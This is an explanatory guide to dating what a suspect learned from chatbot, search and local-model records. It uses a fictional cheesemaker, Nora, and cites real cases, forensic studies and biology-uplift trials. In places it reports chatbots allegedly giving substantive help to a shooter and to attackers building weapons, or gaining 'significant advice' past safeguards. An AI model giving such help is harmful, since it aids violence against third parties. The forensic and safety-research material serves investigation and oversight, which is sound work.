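# Reading when a suspect learned what from chatbot and search logs

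## What can logs be asked to show about a suspect's knowledge?

Chatbot and search logs are the records a person leaves by typing questions into a system such as ChatGPT or Google. Police have used search histories for years and have recently begun to use chatbot conversations too. Making a toxin or a chemical agent takes technical skill that most people lack, so after a biological or chemical attack investigators will want to know where the suspect got it, a question that ordinary murder cases rarely raise. If the suspect spent months putting questions to a chatbot, the logs could help show which parts of that skill came from the conversations and which came from elsewhere.

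The answer matters to others besides the jury. A counter-terrorism service needs to know whether anyone who taught the suspect is still at large. Chatbot companies and their regulators need to know whether a safeguard failed. The answer may also affect liability. In spring 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave "significant advice" to the suspect in a university shooting (Levenson, *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, 2026).

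At the end of March, Nora, a fictional office worker, serves a hard cheese she made herself, and an investigator wants to know how she learned to make it. Her laptop and phone hold artefacts, which are traces that software leaves on a device or in an account, such as a history entry or a cached conversation. The company behind the chatbot holds its own copy of her activity, called the provider record. The investigator builds a timeline by putting the entries from all sources in chronological order, each with its source and margin of error. Coverage is the share of Nora's relevant activity that the surviving records contain, and it may be incomplete.

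Most entries on the timeline will be trivial. The ones worth arguing over concern key items, meaning facts or techniques without which the project would have failed. Four will do for Nora:

- Milk needs rennet, an enzyme preparation, to set into a firm curd.
- Long-life milk will not set properly, so she has to use fresh.
- The curd is ready to cut when it breaks cleanly over a knife.
- The pressed cheese needs salt if it is to keep.

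For each key item, the investigator looks for the dates of two entries. The first mention is the earliest surviving entry in which Nora's own words contain the item. The first supply is the earliest surviving entry in which a chatbot reply, a web page or some other source presents the item to her. Both definitions are limited to surviving entries because an earlier one may once have existed. Nora also asks a troubleshooting question about her second batch, which stayed runny. A troubleshooting question is one about why an attempt failed or how to correct it. She spends a week trying to set milk with thistle flowers before giving up. The thistles are a dead end, meaning an approach she pursued and then dropped.

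### Being shown a fact and being able to act on it

On 3 February, a chatbot reply to Nora said that long-life milk will not form a firm curd. Labelling that entry "learned on 3 February" would be ambiguous, because "learned" could mean any of five things, each of which requires different evidence.

| What may be true of Nora | What it means for the milk | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
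| She was shown it | The statement appeared on her screen | The log, provided that it includes the replies |
| She understood it | She can apply it to a carton that the reply did not cover | Follow-up questions in her own words |
| She believed it | She takes the statement to be true | She stops checking it elsewhere, or spends money on the strength of it |
| She used it | She made a batch with fresh milk because of it | Receipts, photographs, leftovers |
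| She could do it by hand | She gets a curd that cuts cleanly, more than once | The cheese itself, repeat batches, witnesses |

A log directly records only that Nora was shown the sentence about milk, and only if it includes the chatbot's replies as well as her messages. In a Brazilian case, investigators received a suspect's messages to ChatGPT but not the replies, according to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT* (2026). Those records can't show what the man saw. Even when a log includes the replies, the suspect may not have read them in full. The sentence about milk could be in the ninth paragraph of a reply that Nora stopped reading after the second.

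Whether a suspect believed what a chatbot said deserves more attention than it usually gets, because chatbots can be wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial in which novices attempted biology tasks. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The number of technical statements a suspect was shown is therefore a poor measure of how many facts they learned. Some statements were false, and a user who has lost a batch to bad advice may distrust the true ones. If Nora ruins the milk by following a wrong temperature from the chatbot, its advice has affected her actions without adding to her knowledge.

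Logs can hold indirect evidence that a suspect used information. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reported that the perpetrator of a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 had sent ChatGPT a photograph of a part she had made and, some weeks later, described a fault in it. Entries like these are fairly good evidence that someone was working on a real object, but they do not establish whose advice went into it. A typed claim of success without a picture is weaker evidence, because people boast to chatbots and make things up.

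The widest gap is between using instructions and having the manual skill to do the work. An Indian defence institute's count, cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists more than 40 plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s involving ricin, a toxin from castor seeds. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally produced crude material. Active Site, which organised the 2025 trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that only about 6% of the novices completed all three core tasks, and that the share was low both with and without a chatbot. Nora may be able to recite the rule about the clean break and still cut the curd too early, because she hasn't learned to feel when it is ready.

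Proving one row of the table also doesn't prove the rows before it. A cook can follow a recipe to the letter without understanding the facts it relies on. Someone who doubts a tip may try it anyway to see whether it works. A person who grew up on a dairy farm may be skilled at making cheese without ever having met the rule in words, so her logs would not contain it. An investigator who has proved from the cheese that a suspect could make it therefore can't infer that she learned how from the chatbot.

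### The rival explanations for each item

Suppose the evidence does establish that by March Nora knew about long-life milk. There are three ways in which she could have come by it:

- She knew it before the recorded period began, perhaps from her grandmother's kitchen.
- She learned it during that period from a person, a book, a video or a web page, or worked it out from her own failed batches.
- She got it from the chatbot.

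The reply of 3 February fits all three. If Nora's grandmother taught her about milk twenty years ago, the chatbot could still have repeated it that day, and the log entry would look the same. Prior knowledge therefore has a slightly wider meaning here than in everyday use. It covers anything Nora knew before the chatbot presented it, whether she learned it in childhood, from a video she watched on 2 February, or from any other source.

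The sources of a suspect's knowledge are not always easy to separate. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links, and a chatbot may look up a page and paraphrase it, so that the suspect learns from the chatbot a fact that originated on the page. People also forget things and learn them again. Analysts can handle such cases as long as they state in their report which meaning of "source" they are using.

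Each of the four key items Nora knew has three possible explanations, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible histories. The chatbot supplied everything in exactly one of them, so a single verdict on the whole project, such as "she learned cheesemaking from AI", is easily wrong. Most of the other histories are mixtures. For example, she might have known about salt all her life, found rennet in a video, got the warning about long-life milk from the chatbot and learned about the clean break at the stove. A percentage such as "a quarter of her knowledge came from AI" is no better, because it leaves out which quarter, and all four items were necessary.

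Each piece of evidence also bears mainly on one item of knowledge. Analysts can express its strength as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. Suppose that on 1 February, before any surviving reply mentions rennet, Nora asks whether vegetarian rennet is as strong as the calf kind. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 1 in 20 people who already know about rennet would ask this at that stage, compared with 1 in 1,000 people who still have to learn of it from a chatbot (they might have met the word in a conversation that no longer exists). The ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.001, or 50, in favour of prior knowledge. This is strong evidence about rennet, but it has almost no bearing on whether she knew about the milk, except that people who know one thing about cheese tend to know others. An analyst who relies on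 that tendency should say so.

### Source, counterfactual and intent

So far we have discussed the source question, which is where an item came from. People easily confuse it with the question of whether the suspect would have managed without the chatbot. That second question is counterfactual because it concerns events that did not happen. Uplift is the usual word for how much more a person can do because of AI than they could do without it.

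Whether the chatbot supplied a fact is a separate question from what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot told Nora the fact about rennet, but an unopened cookbook on her shelf explains it in the first chapter. The chatbot was the source, but without it she would probably have lost only an evening. Now suppose the chatbot supplied no fact about the clean break and only suggested a cheesemaking club in the next town, where a member guided her hand. The member was the source, but without the chatbot Nora might never have found the club, and the cheese would have failed on that one item however much she knew about the other three.

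A log is much better suited to answering the source question than the counterfactual one. What Nora would have done without the chatbot depends on the books within reach, the people she could have asked, her patience and her time, and little of that appears in a chat history. Researchers study the counterfactual by experiment. As METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) explains, the 2025 trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either chatbots or only the internet, to see whether AI let them do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Such a trial measures an average over a group, and applying it to one suspect takes further argument. Knowing what the model could have provided also doesn't establish how much it helped her. In the computer-based tasks of *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so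 the novices evidently left much of the available help unused.

Courts have mostly looked to these logs for evidence of intent rather than knowledge. Levenson quotes lawyers who say chatbot histories, like Google searches, can reveal a person's motive, actions and state of mind. Malkin (2026), in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*, likewise treats them as a way to show mens rea, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. Even inferring intent from the logs is open to dispute, and a defence lawyer in a Los Angeles arson case told Levenson that ChatGPT logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene".

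A log entry that is strong evidence of intent may be useless as evidence of knowledge, or may even suggest that the suspect lacked it. Suppose Nora lives in a country that has banned cheese, and she asks how to make milk set. A prosecutor would read the question as a sign that she meant to make cheese, but it also suggests that on that day she did not yet know how, or at least was not sure. If she asks whether the neighbours would smell anything, that is evidence of her state of mind but not of where she learned about rennet. So an analysis that a court accepted as proof of intent can't simply be reused to show what a suspect learned from a chatbot. The analyst has to go back to the duller entries, which a prosecutor had little reason to print.

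Biological attribution is also a separate inquiry, though it uses similar vocabulary. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) is about tracing a pathogen to its origin, such as a natural spillover or a laboratory accident. This could identify where an agent came from without showing how the person who released it learned to handle it.

### What investigators have published

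A limited search of public sources up to 5 December 2026 found no investigation of a biological or chemical attack that lists each thing the suspect knew and where it came from. Such an analysis may exist in a sealed court file or a classified report, and there may have been little occasion for one. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, 2026). The use of AI in a plot is compatible with all of the rival explanations. In an October 2026 speech reported in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* (2026), the head of MI5, the British security service, described AI's potential to change the stakes on biological weapons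 as "not yet realised".

The closest case found is from November 2025, when Indian police arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men on suspicion of planning to poison people with ricin. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about the toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers contributed anything to the alleged plot.

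The doctor could also have learned about the toxin elsewhere. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reported that he had a medical degree from China and an alleged handler abroad, and that poisons such as ricin are common in the literature of the group he allegedly worked for. The degree makes it likely that he already knew what the toxin does to the body, but it is much weaker evidence that he knew how to prepare it. A single verdict on the whole plot would obscure that difference. His ability to prepare it is just as unsettled. An official told ThePrint that the group's process "seemed to be perfect", although the work was unfinished and the police were still waiting to learn how pure the material was.

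India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026. Its statement, as published in ThePrint's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bioterror plot* (2026), describes foreign handlers, reconnaissance, weapons and a home laboratory, but does not mention chatbots or search histories. Neither of the two ThePrint reports gives the date when any technical step first appears in the doctor's own words or in anything a chatbot showed him.

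## Which records exist, and what does each one capture?

An investigator can tell when information was first mentioned or supplied only from a record that contains the words themselves, and many records don't. Nora's browser history may show that she opened a chatbot's website at 19:02 on 3 February, but not what she typed there. Some programs keep a user's questions but not the replies, so an investigator can't use their records to date what the chatbot supplied.

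Most of the published research concerns OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Even a guide for forensic examiners published in August 2026 started with OpenAI's products and left Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for later releases, according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026*. Findings about ChatGPT may not hold for other chatbots.

### The provider record and the user's export

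For a cloud chatbot, the provider usually has the fullest record. OpenAI's retention policy, as reported in Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court*, is to keep chats in a user's account until the user deletes them. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI lists prompts and uploaded files, images, audio and video among the content it collects.

Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), US agencies can obtain non-content data, such as a name, an email address or payment details, with a subpoena, but they need a search warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of conversations. A police file labelled "records from OpenAI" may therefore contain no conversations. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data and disclosed data in response to 146. It received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response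 to 62.

The wording of a request also limits what the record covers. OpenAI requires the agency to identify the account, the categories of data and the time period, and it provides only what the legal process specifies. If the warrant for Nora's account runs from 1 January to 31 March, a conversation about rennet from the previous November will be missing, and an entry in January will look like her first contact with the subject. Someone investigating prior knowledge therefore has reason to request a longer period than someone investigating intent, although a judge may not grant it. Similarly, a request that covers only the user's messages may produce a record without replies, like the one in the Brazilian case.

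Investigators can also start with a prompt and look for the person who wrote it. In the first known federal warrant of its kind, US law enforcement required OpenAI to identify an unknown user by searching for prompts, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence*.

The user can also download a copy. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* (early December 2026 version) describes a ZIP file with the conversations in JSON, a machine-readable text format. The file also includes a viewer page and may hold data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An examiner with this export should work from the JSON rather than a printout of the viewer. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing the two formats in an older export can reveal additional timestamps and details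 of shared files.

Users of ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans can't export their own data, so the investigator has to get the data through the employer. Relativity, which makes software for legal document review, says the data its product collects from ChatGPT Enterprise includes the text of each prompt and each response, with a separate time for each. OpenAI keeps employers' compliance logs for 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*, so those logs may cover a much shorter period than the chats.

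The user has had control of an exported file, so an investigator should compare it with the provider's record where both exist. An export can also put conversations at the wrong point on a timeline. OpenAI explains how a user can upload exported conversations to a new chat in another account, where they serve as reference material but do not join that account's history. If Nora did this in March, her new account would show a single March upload containing questions she asked in November. The analyst has to date those questions by the times inside the file.

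### Chatbot apps on computers and phones

The device is useful even when the provider cooperates. It may reveal an account nobody knew about and can show which machine the user was sitting at. Many chatbot apps also keep a local copy of conversations.

Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues looked for such copies on one Windows 11 computer. They acted out a fraud with the ChatGPT app and then examined the machine with five tools:

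- FTK Imager copied the drive.
- Magnet RAM Capture copied the computer's working memory.
- Autopsy searched the copied drive and arranged its files by time.
- Wireshark recorded network traffic.
- Hex Workshop displayed the raw bytes of an exported account.

Wanniarachchi Kankanamge and colleagues copied the computer's working memory before and after removing the app. Both copies contained part of an email that ChatGPT had written, so a reply can remain in memory after the app is removed. The text survived because nobody had restarted the computer, and working memory is normally lost when the power goes off. Traces in the Windows registry, a database of system settings, survived a shutdown, but they mainly showed that the app had once been on the computer. The network recording showed connections to ChatGPT's servers, but the study reports no conversation text from it. The study also doesn't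 report what share of the messages the team sent was recovered.

A smaller test gives more detail about the conversation text. *David Cowen Sunday Funday Challenge* (ogmini, 2025) describes installing the ChatGPT app on a virtual Windows 11 machine, chatting about snow, and finding both sides of the conversation in a local database in the app's folder. An uploaded picture appeared in the conversation only as an identifier, but searching for that identifier elsewhere led to the picture itself in the app's cache, under its original file name. The sign-in left entries in the browser history and the app's cache, which together showed six steps over 79 seconds. The test did not cover voice conversations or temporary chats.

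Both reports date from the first half of 2025, and the apps may have changed since then. *Resilience of forensic evidence acquisition under database schema drift* (Azahari, Oliveri and Balzarotti, 2026) found that Android apps continually alter the structure of their databases, which can disrupt established methods of extracting them. An examiner who relies on a published result should repeat the test with the app version on the suspect's device.

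Phone apps differ in what they store and in what format. Dakota State University (2023) found ChatGPT conversations in JSON files on an iPhone. *Forensic analysis of ChatGPT*, a training session from the forensic software company Magnet Forensics, also lists log files and protobuf, a compact binary format, for iOS and Android. *Ex Machina* (2026), a study of AI companion apps, extracted conversation logs in plain text. The study used a simulated Android phone with full administrator access, which an examiner may not be able to get on a locked handset.

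Account details can be useful even without any conversations. *A Forensic Look at the Grok Android App* (Digital4n6 with Damien, 2026) found the user's name, email address and account identifier in the Android app for Grok, xAI's chatbot. An investigator needs details like these to request the conversations from the provider.

Investigators may recover more by combining several sources than by relying on one. In *Forensic Investigations in the Age of AI* (2025), Alnaqbi, Alblooshi and colleagues combined memory, phone and network evidence from a Windows computer and an Android phone. They recovered ChatGPT interaction histories and session tokens, which are codes that keep a user signed in.

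### Models that run on the user's own computer

Some programs run a language model on the user's own machine, so there may be no provider record to request. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, compared three of them, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, using six test machines to run each program on Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux. He ran the same ten prompts on each machine, some with unique keywords that would be easy to find, then shut the machine down and searched a copy of its disk.

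LM Studio, which has an ordinary chat window, kept the most. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and all ten replies on both systems, with their times and the name of the model. The program saves each conversation as a separate JSON file, named for the time the conversation began, in milliseconds since the start of 1970. A file called 1770145200000.json would therefore hold a conversation that began at 19:00 UTC on 3 February 2026. If Nora returned to that chat in March and asked about salt, the file name would still show the February date, so the analyst also needs the times inside the file.

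Ollama's history file held all ten prompts that Murtuza typed at the command line, but no replies. It did not record prompts that came from other programs, and Ollama often runs behind another program that supplies the chat window. For llama.cpp, he relied on the operating system's list of typed commands, which contained some prompts and no replies. Ten prompts on a clean machine are enough to show where the text is stored, but too few to estimate how much of several months' use would survive.

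In *LangurTrace*, Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) ran a larger test on Windows 11, covering ChatGPT and six local programs, including Ollama and LM Studio. They performed each action at least 50 times per program, in varying order. Their tool for extracting conversations, also called LangurTrace, retrieved everything the testers had not deleted. Two of the programs, Chatbox and Msty, stored the time of every message and the name of the model in use. GPT4All stored the full contents of an uploaded file in the conversation record.

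Chatbox can also connect to a cloud model such as ChatGPT through an API key, a code that lets one company's program use another company's service. Jeong and colleagues explain that Chatbox then stores the history on the user's computer and sends it with each new message, and that the cloud provider typically does not keep it as a conversation. So if Nora asked about rennet on ChatGPT's website and about salt through Chatbox, the first conversation would be in OpenAI's records and the second mainly on her laptop, even if she used the same OpenAI account for both. An investigator who checked only OpenAI's records could conclude that she never asked about salt.

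If the suspect used a local model, the examiner may have the model itself. Both studies found files and identifiers that reveal exactly which model a user downloaded. If only Nora's questions survive, the examiner can put them to an identical copy and see whether the replies mention long-life milk. Replies vary between runs and depend on the settings and the earlier conversation, so the test shows what the model could produce but not what appeared on her screen.

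### Branches in a conversation

The underlying record of a chat can be a tree, although a printed copy looks like a list of questions and answers in chronological order. ChatGPT creates a branch when a user edits an earlier question or asks for a fresh reply. In ChatGPT exports, each message has long included a link to the message before it, so two versions of a question can follow from the same point. The file also identifies the branch last in use. OpenAI's help page on exports does not describe this layout, so an examiner should confirm it with a test account before relying on it.

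A hidden branch can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Nora asks at 19:02 why her milk won't set, and the chatbot replies that long-life milk does not form a firm curd. At 19:05 she edits her question to ask why her *long-life* milk won't set, and the chatbot answers again. The conversation on her screen now starts with the edited question. Someone who reads only that branch will see Nora mention long-life milk before any reply does, which looks like prior knowledge, even though she got the idea from the reply in the abandoned branch.

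Regenerated replies cause a similar problem. If Nora asks for a second answer to the same question, the advice about salt may appear only in the answer she rejected, which she may still have read. A request for a provider record should therefore cover every version of every message and the links between them.

The user may not have written all the text logged under their name. People paste in text from web pages. Some chatbots also suggest follow-up questions, and clicking one sends it as if the user had typed it. A clicked suggestion should not count as the user's first mention of a topic, but the record may not show whether the user clicked or typed it.

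### Pictures, voice and memory

A keyword search covers only text. Nora might photograph the page on rennet in her cookbook, upload it and ask, "Is this right?" Her message wouldn't contain the word "rennet", so the first surviving mention would seem to be in the chatbot's reply. But the picture would prove that she had the book's explanation before the chatbot replied. In ogmini's test, the conversation held only an identifier for the picture, so an examiner who collects the conversation without the associated files would lose that evidence.

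LM Studio users can attach documents too. Murtuza lists a folder where the program may keep the uploaded files and readable text from them. If one of the files is a cheesemaking manual, the suspect could have learned any key item it contains from the manual instead of the chatbot.

When a user speaks to a chatbot, the surviving record may be a software-generated transcript. The software might transcribe "rennet" as "rent it", and a search for "rennet" would then miss Nora's first mention of it. An analyst can check the transcript against the audio if the provider still has it. OpenAI lists audio among the content it collects, but its help page on exports does not specify whether the download includes recordings.

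A chatbot's memory feature carries information from one conversation into the next, which complicates the record in two ways. Nora may leave a fact out of her question because the chatbot already has it, so a short question is poor evidence that she didn't know it. The chatbot may also bring up fresh milk only because Nora mentioned it a month earlier. An analyst who had only the later conversation would wrongly conclude that the chatbot introduced it.

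Standing instructions, which a user writes once and the program applies to later chats, can have the same effect. Jeong and colleagues found that Chatbox stores these instructions with each conversation. OpenAI's page on exports doesn't mention saved memories, and the current list of memories may not match what the chatbot had available in February. The analyst should ask the provider for earlier versions and note in the timeline if there are none.

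### Agents that search and act

An agent is an AI system that responds to a single instruction by carrying out a series of steps, such as searching the web, opening pages or running commands. Agents that run on the user's computer often leave detailed records. IRFlow Timeline's *AI Artifacts* describes a forensic tool that imports records from Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and several similar programs. For each entry, the tool keeps a timestamp, the full text, the role of whoever produced it and any action the agent took. The companion guide, IRFlow Timeline's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, explains that the tool collects prompts and replies as well as actions.

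The role and action fields matter because an agent can produce dozens of entries that its user never sees. Suppose Nora asks an agent why her curd is soft. It runs eight searches and opens twelve pages, one of which covers long-life milk, and returns a short summary that doesn't mention the milk. None of the eight queries can be Nora's first mention, because she didn't type them. The page about milk is not a first supply either, because the agent never showed it to her.

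If the agent works inside Nora's browser, its visits may appear in her history among her own. If it works on the provider's servers, her browser history may contain none of them, leaving traces only in the provider record or the agent's own log. An analyst should therefore mark each timeline entry as the person's, the agent's, or unknown.

### Search records and AI summaries

A browser history typically stores each page's address and title and the time of the visit. The address of a results page usually contains the search terms, so the history is a good record of what people looked for, though not of what they read. The browser's cache sometimes holds all or part of a page, and browser databases can contain fragments of chatbot conversations, but neither is a complete archive.

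The search company may have its own copy. If the user was signed in with search history on, the account will usually list queries and the results the user opened, from every device on that account. The wording of a query may not be the user's own here either, because search engines complete half-typed queries and suggest related ones. Nora might have typed "vegetarian rennet strength" in full or picked it from a list of suggestions.

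Analysts could once treat search and chatbot records as separate. A search produced a list of links, and a click showed which page the user opened. Now AI-written summaries appear above the links, and the user may read one without clicking anything. The browser history still holds only the address and the query.

Suppose Nora searches on the evening of 2 February for why milk won't set, and the AI summary above the links mentions long-life milk. She closes the page. The next day a chatbot tells her the same thing, and its reply is preserved in full. On the timeline, her search shows only that she had a problem with the milk, so the chatbot appears to have given her the fact first. The search engine's AI had already done so, and a regulator who relied on the timeline to find out which company's safeguards had failed would investigate the wrong company.

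A limited review of public sources found no statement from a search company on whether it keeps the text of the summaries it shows each user. Repeating the suspect's search months later is a weak substitute, since the system may write a different summary or none. An investigator can ask the company for the text shown on that date and look for a cached copy or screenshot on the device. If neither approach recovers the text, the search should stay on the timeline as an occasion when the suspect may have seen the item, with the summary's content marked as unknown.

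When a chatbot paraphrases a web page, that page may never appear in the user's browser history. If the reply includes links, the analyst can trace the fact to the page, although the page may have changed since.

### The sources side by side

The entries for individual programs describe the versions that the studies tested.

| Source | The user's words | The reply | Times | What an investigator could miss |
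|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider record | Yes, if the legal request covers content | Yes, if the request covers it | Separate times for prompt and reply in ChatGPT Enterprise; other plans may differ | Anything outside the account, period or categories in the request |
| ChatGPT export | Yes | Yes | In the JSON file | Other accounts; possibly voice recordings and memories |
| ChatGPT app for Windows | Yes, in ogmini's test | Yes, in the same test | Sign-in steps | Conversations in a format that has since changed |
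| Phone apps | Depends on the app | Depends on the app | Depends on the app | Data that the examiner can't reach on a locked phone |
| LM Studio | Yes | Yes | Start of the conversation in the file name, further times inside | Conversations in other programs |
| Ollama's history file | Only prompts typed at the command line | No | Order of the prompts | Prompts from other programs |
| llama.cpp | Some, in the computer's command history | No | Depends on the command history | Most of the conversation |
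| Agent logs | Yes | Yes | Time of each entry | Whether the user saw what the agent found |
| Browser history | Search terms, usually | No | Time of the visit | AI summaries and the text of pages |
| Browser cache | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often the time of saving | Pages that the browser did not save |
| Search-account history | Queries, if history was on | Unclear for AI summaries | Time of the search | Searches made while signed out |

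## How are entries from different sources put in one order?

Nora's laptop, her phone and the chatbot company's servers each have their own clock. To tell whether Nora wrote about long-life milk before a reply mentioned it, an investigator has to make the times comparable, which is mostly arithmetic. Knowing which event a recorded time refers to is often harder, and experts in the American murder trials of Karen Read and Casey Anthony disagreed about how to read the entries.

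### From raw entries to a timeline

The investigator first extracts each entry with its raw time value, the name of the field that held it and the file it came from. The raw value is kept because forensic programs convert times before displaying them and sometimes convert them wrongly. In 2008 Firefox stored the time of a visit in microseconds since the start of 1970, according to Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* (2011). Nobody can read such a number at a glance, so a bad conversion is easy to miss.

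The next step is to convert every entry to one time zone, normally UTC, the world's reference time. Suppose Nora lives in Britain, where clocks match UTC in winter and moved an hour ahead on 29 March 2026. A search she made at 19:30 local time on 30 March happened at 18:30 UTC. If the laptop's entries are in local time and the investigator forgets to convert them, only those from the last three days of March will be an hour out, so checking a few February entries wouldn't reveal the mistake.

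The device's clock may also be wrong. The investigator measures its error by comparing the times that the device and a server recorded for the same event, such as an upload. Suppose Nora's laptop was 120 seconds behind the server on 20 January and 176 seconds behind on 17 February. It lost 56 seconds in 28 days, or 2 seconds a day. On 3 February, 14 days after the first measurement, it was therefore about 120 + 14 × 2 = 148 seconds slow, so the investigator adds 2 minutes 28 seconds to the laptop's entries for that day.

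This estimate assumes that the clock drifted steadily. Most computers periodically reset their clocks over the internet, and a reset between the two measurements would invalidate the estimate, so the investigator should check the system log for one. A single measurement on the day the police seize the laptop is weaker still, because it shows only how wrong the clock was that day.

After correcting the times, the investigator merges the entries into one list and looks for duplicates. If Nora's browser synchronises her history, one search for rennet may appear on her laptop, on her phone and in her search account. Counting it three times would overstate her interest in rennet. The phone's copy may also show when the phone received it, which could be hours after the search. The investigator should group the copies under one event but keep them all, since they may help to check the time. Two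 identical searches 40 seconds apart are harder to classify, because Nora may have searched twice. The investigator can treat them as one event if they share an identifier, but not just because the words match.

Finally, each entry gets a margin of error to cover clock error and delays in recording. Patkin (2025), in *Karen Read murder trial*, reports testimony that an iPhone took 15 to 50 seconds on average to record that it had stopped moving. Such a delay makes the margin lopsided, because the event can only have happened before the phone recorded it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Mobile Device Forensic Analysis*, a guide from an American working group on digital evidence, describes differences in timestamps between a phone's own data and the phone company's records as expected, so small mismatches between sources are not a sign of tampering.

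Three of Nora's entries for 3 February might then look like this:

| Entry | Time in the source | Correction | Corrected time (UTC) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop: she searches for why milk won't set | 18:57:32 | +2 min 28 s | 19:00:00 | ±30 s |
| Phone: she types a note, "get fresh, not long-life" | 19:01:40 | none | 19:01:40 | ±30 s |
| Provider record: a reply says long-life milk won't form a firm curd | 19:02:00 | none | 19:02:00 | ±5 s |

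### Which entries can be ordered

If the margins are outer limits, the entry with the earlier time came first whenever the gap between the two times is larger than their margins added together. The search and the reply are 120 seconds apart and their margins total 35, so the search came before the reply. The search and the note are 100 seconds apart and their margins total 60, so the search came before the note too. The note and the reply are only 20 seconds apart and their margins total 35, so either could have come first.

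The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of entries are ordered and others are not. Two histories fit it here. In one, Nora searches, writes the note and then sees the reply, so she must have already known about long-life milk or learned about it from the search. In the other, she searches, reads the reply and then writes the note based on it. A printed timeline would normally list the note above the reply because 19:01:40 is the earlier time, and a reader would assume the first history had been established. The investigator should mark the note and the reply as unordered.

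An analyst can calculate how likely each order is if the margins describe a spread of likely errors instead of hard limits. Suppose each margin covers two standard deviations, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The standard deviations are then 15 and 2.5 seconds, and the standard deviation of the gap is √(15² + 2.5²), or about 15.2 seconds. A measured gap of 20 seconds is about 1.3 times that, which gives a probability of about 91% that the note came first, if nothing else favours either order. That might be enough to guide an inquiry, but it's weak support for a criminal conviction. The figure also covers only random error, so it would be worthless if someone had set the phone's clock wrong by an hour.

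Entries from the same device are easier to order because they share a clock error. If a laptop's clock is 148 seconds slow, the recorded times of two searches made ten seconds apart are both off by the same amount, so the error cancels out. The investigator can rank the searches without knowing the correct time of either, provided that the clock was not reset between them and that both times refer to the same kind of event.

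An investigator can put some entries in order without any clock. A reply comes after the question it answers. In the Firefox history from the Anthony case, Digital Detective found that the record of a web page also held the address of the search that had led to it, so the search must have come first. If Nora's note repeated an unusual phrase from the reply word for word, that would be good evidence that she wrote it afterwards, despite the overlapping margins. The investigator would need to check whether the note and the chatbot had both taken the phrase from the same web page.

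### What a timestamp records

Software timestamps an entry when an event occurs in the program, such as a tab opening, the user switching to it, a page finishing loading, or a copy arriving from another device. None of these is the moment when a person types a query, though some come within a second or two of it.

A timestamp field's name is an unreliable guide to what the field records. In October 2025 The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Mac computers, warned readers to be careful with the "Last opened" time of a Mac file, partly because the system's quick preview complicates it. If Nora had a cheesemaking manual on a Mac, an investigator should find out what updates that time before concluding that she read it on a given evening.

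Browser tabs can cause larger errors. Suppose Nora opens a tab on 1 February and leaves it open, then uses it on 4 February to search for how much salt preserves a cheese. If the browser stores the tab's latest page with the time the tab first opened, a forensic program may date the search to 1 February, three days too early. If a chatbot told her about salt on 3 February, she might have learned about it there, but the wrong date would make it seem that she already knew.

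### The 2:27 search in the Karen Read case

At about 6 a.m. on 29 January 2022, Karen Read and two other women found her boyfriend, the Boston police officer John O'Keefe, lying in the snow in Canton, Massachusetts. Prosecutors accused Read of hitting him with her car. One of the other women, Jennifer McCabe, typed "hos long to die in cold" into Google on her phone. McCabe said she did so at Read's insistence after they found O'Keefe. Read denied this.

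Read's lawyers argued that McCabe had already made the search at 2:27 a.m., hours before anyone reported finding him. WBUR (2024) reported that at the first trial they showed jurors phone data with that time and questioned McCabe about it in cross-examination. They did not dispute that the phone also held later searches. In a motion quoted in Inside Edition's *Karen Read Trial*, they called those searches an attempt to "override" the first one. Police never charged McCabe or named her as a suspect.

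The defence's expert, Richard Green, testified that the search happened "at or before 2:27 a.m.", according to *Karen Read’s defense team called their first 3 witnesses Friday* (2024). He found the search in a write-ahead log, where a phone keeps recent changes before adding them to its main database, and said it was in a deleted state. He based the time on how the phone worked with its exact operating system and on other data from the phone. When a prosecutor asked whether the 2:27 search and the one at 6:24 could be the same, Green said this did not fit the data.

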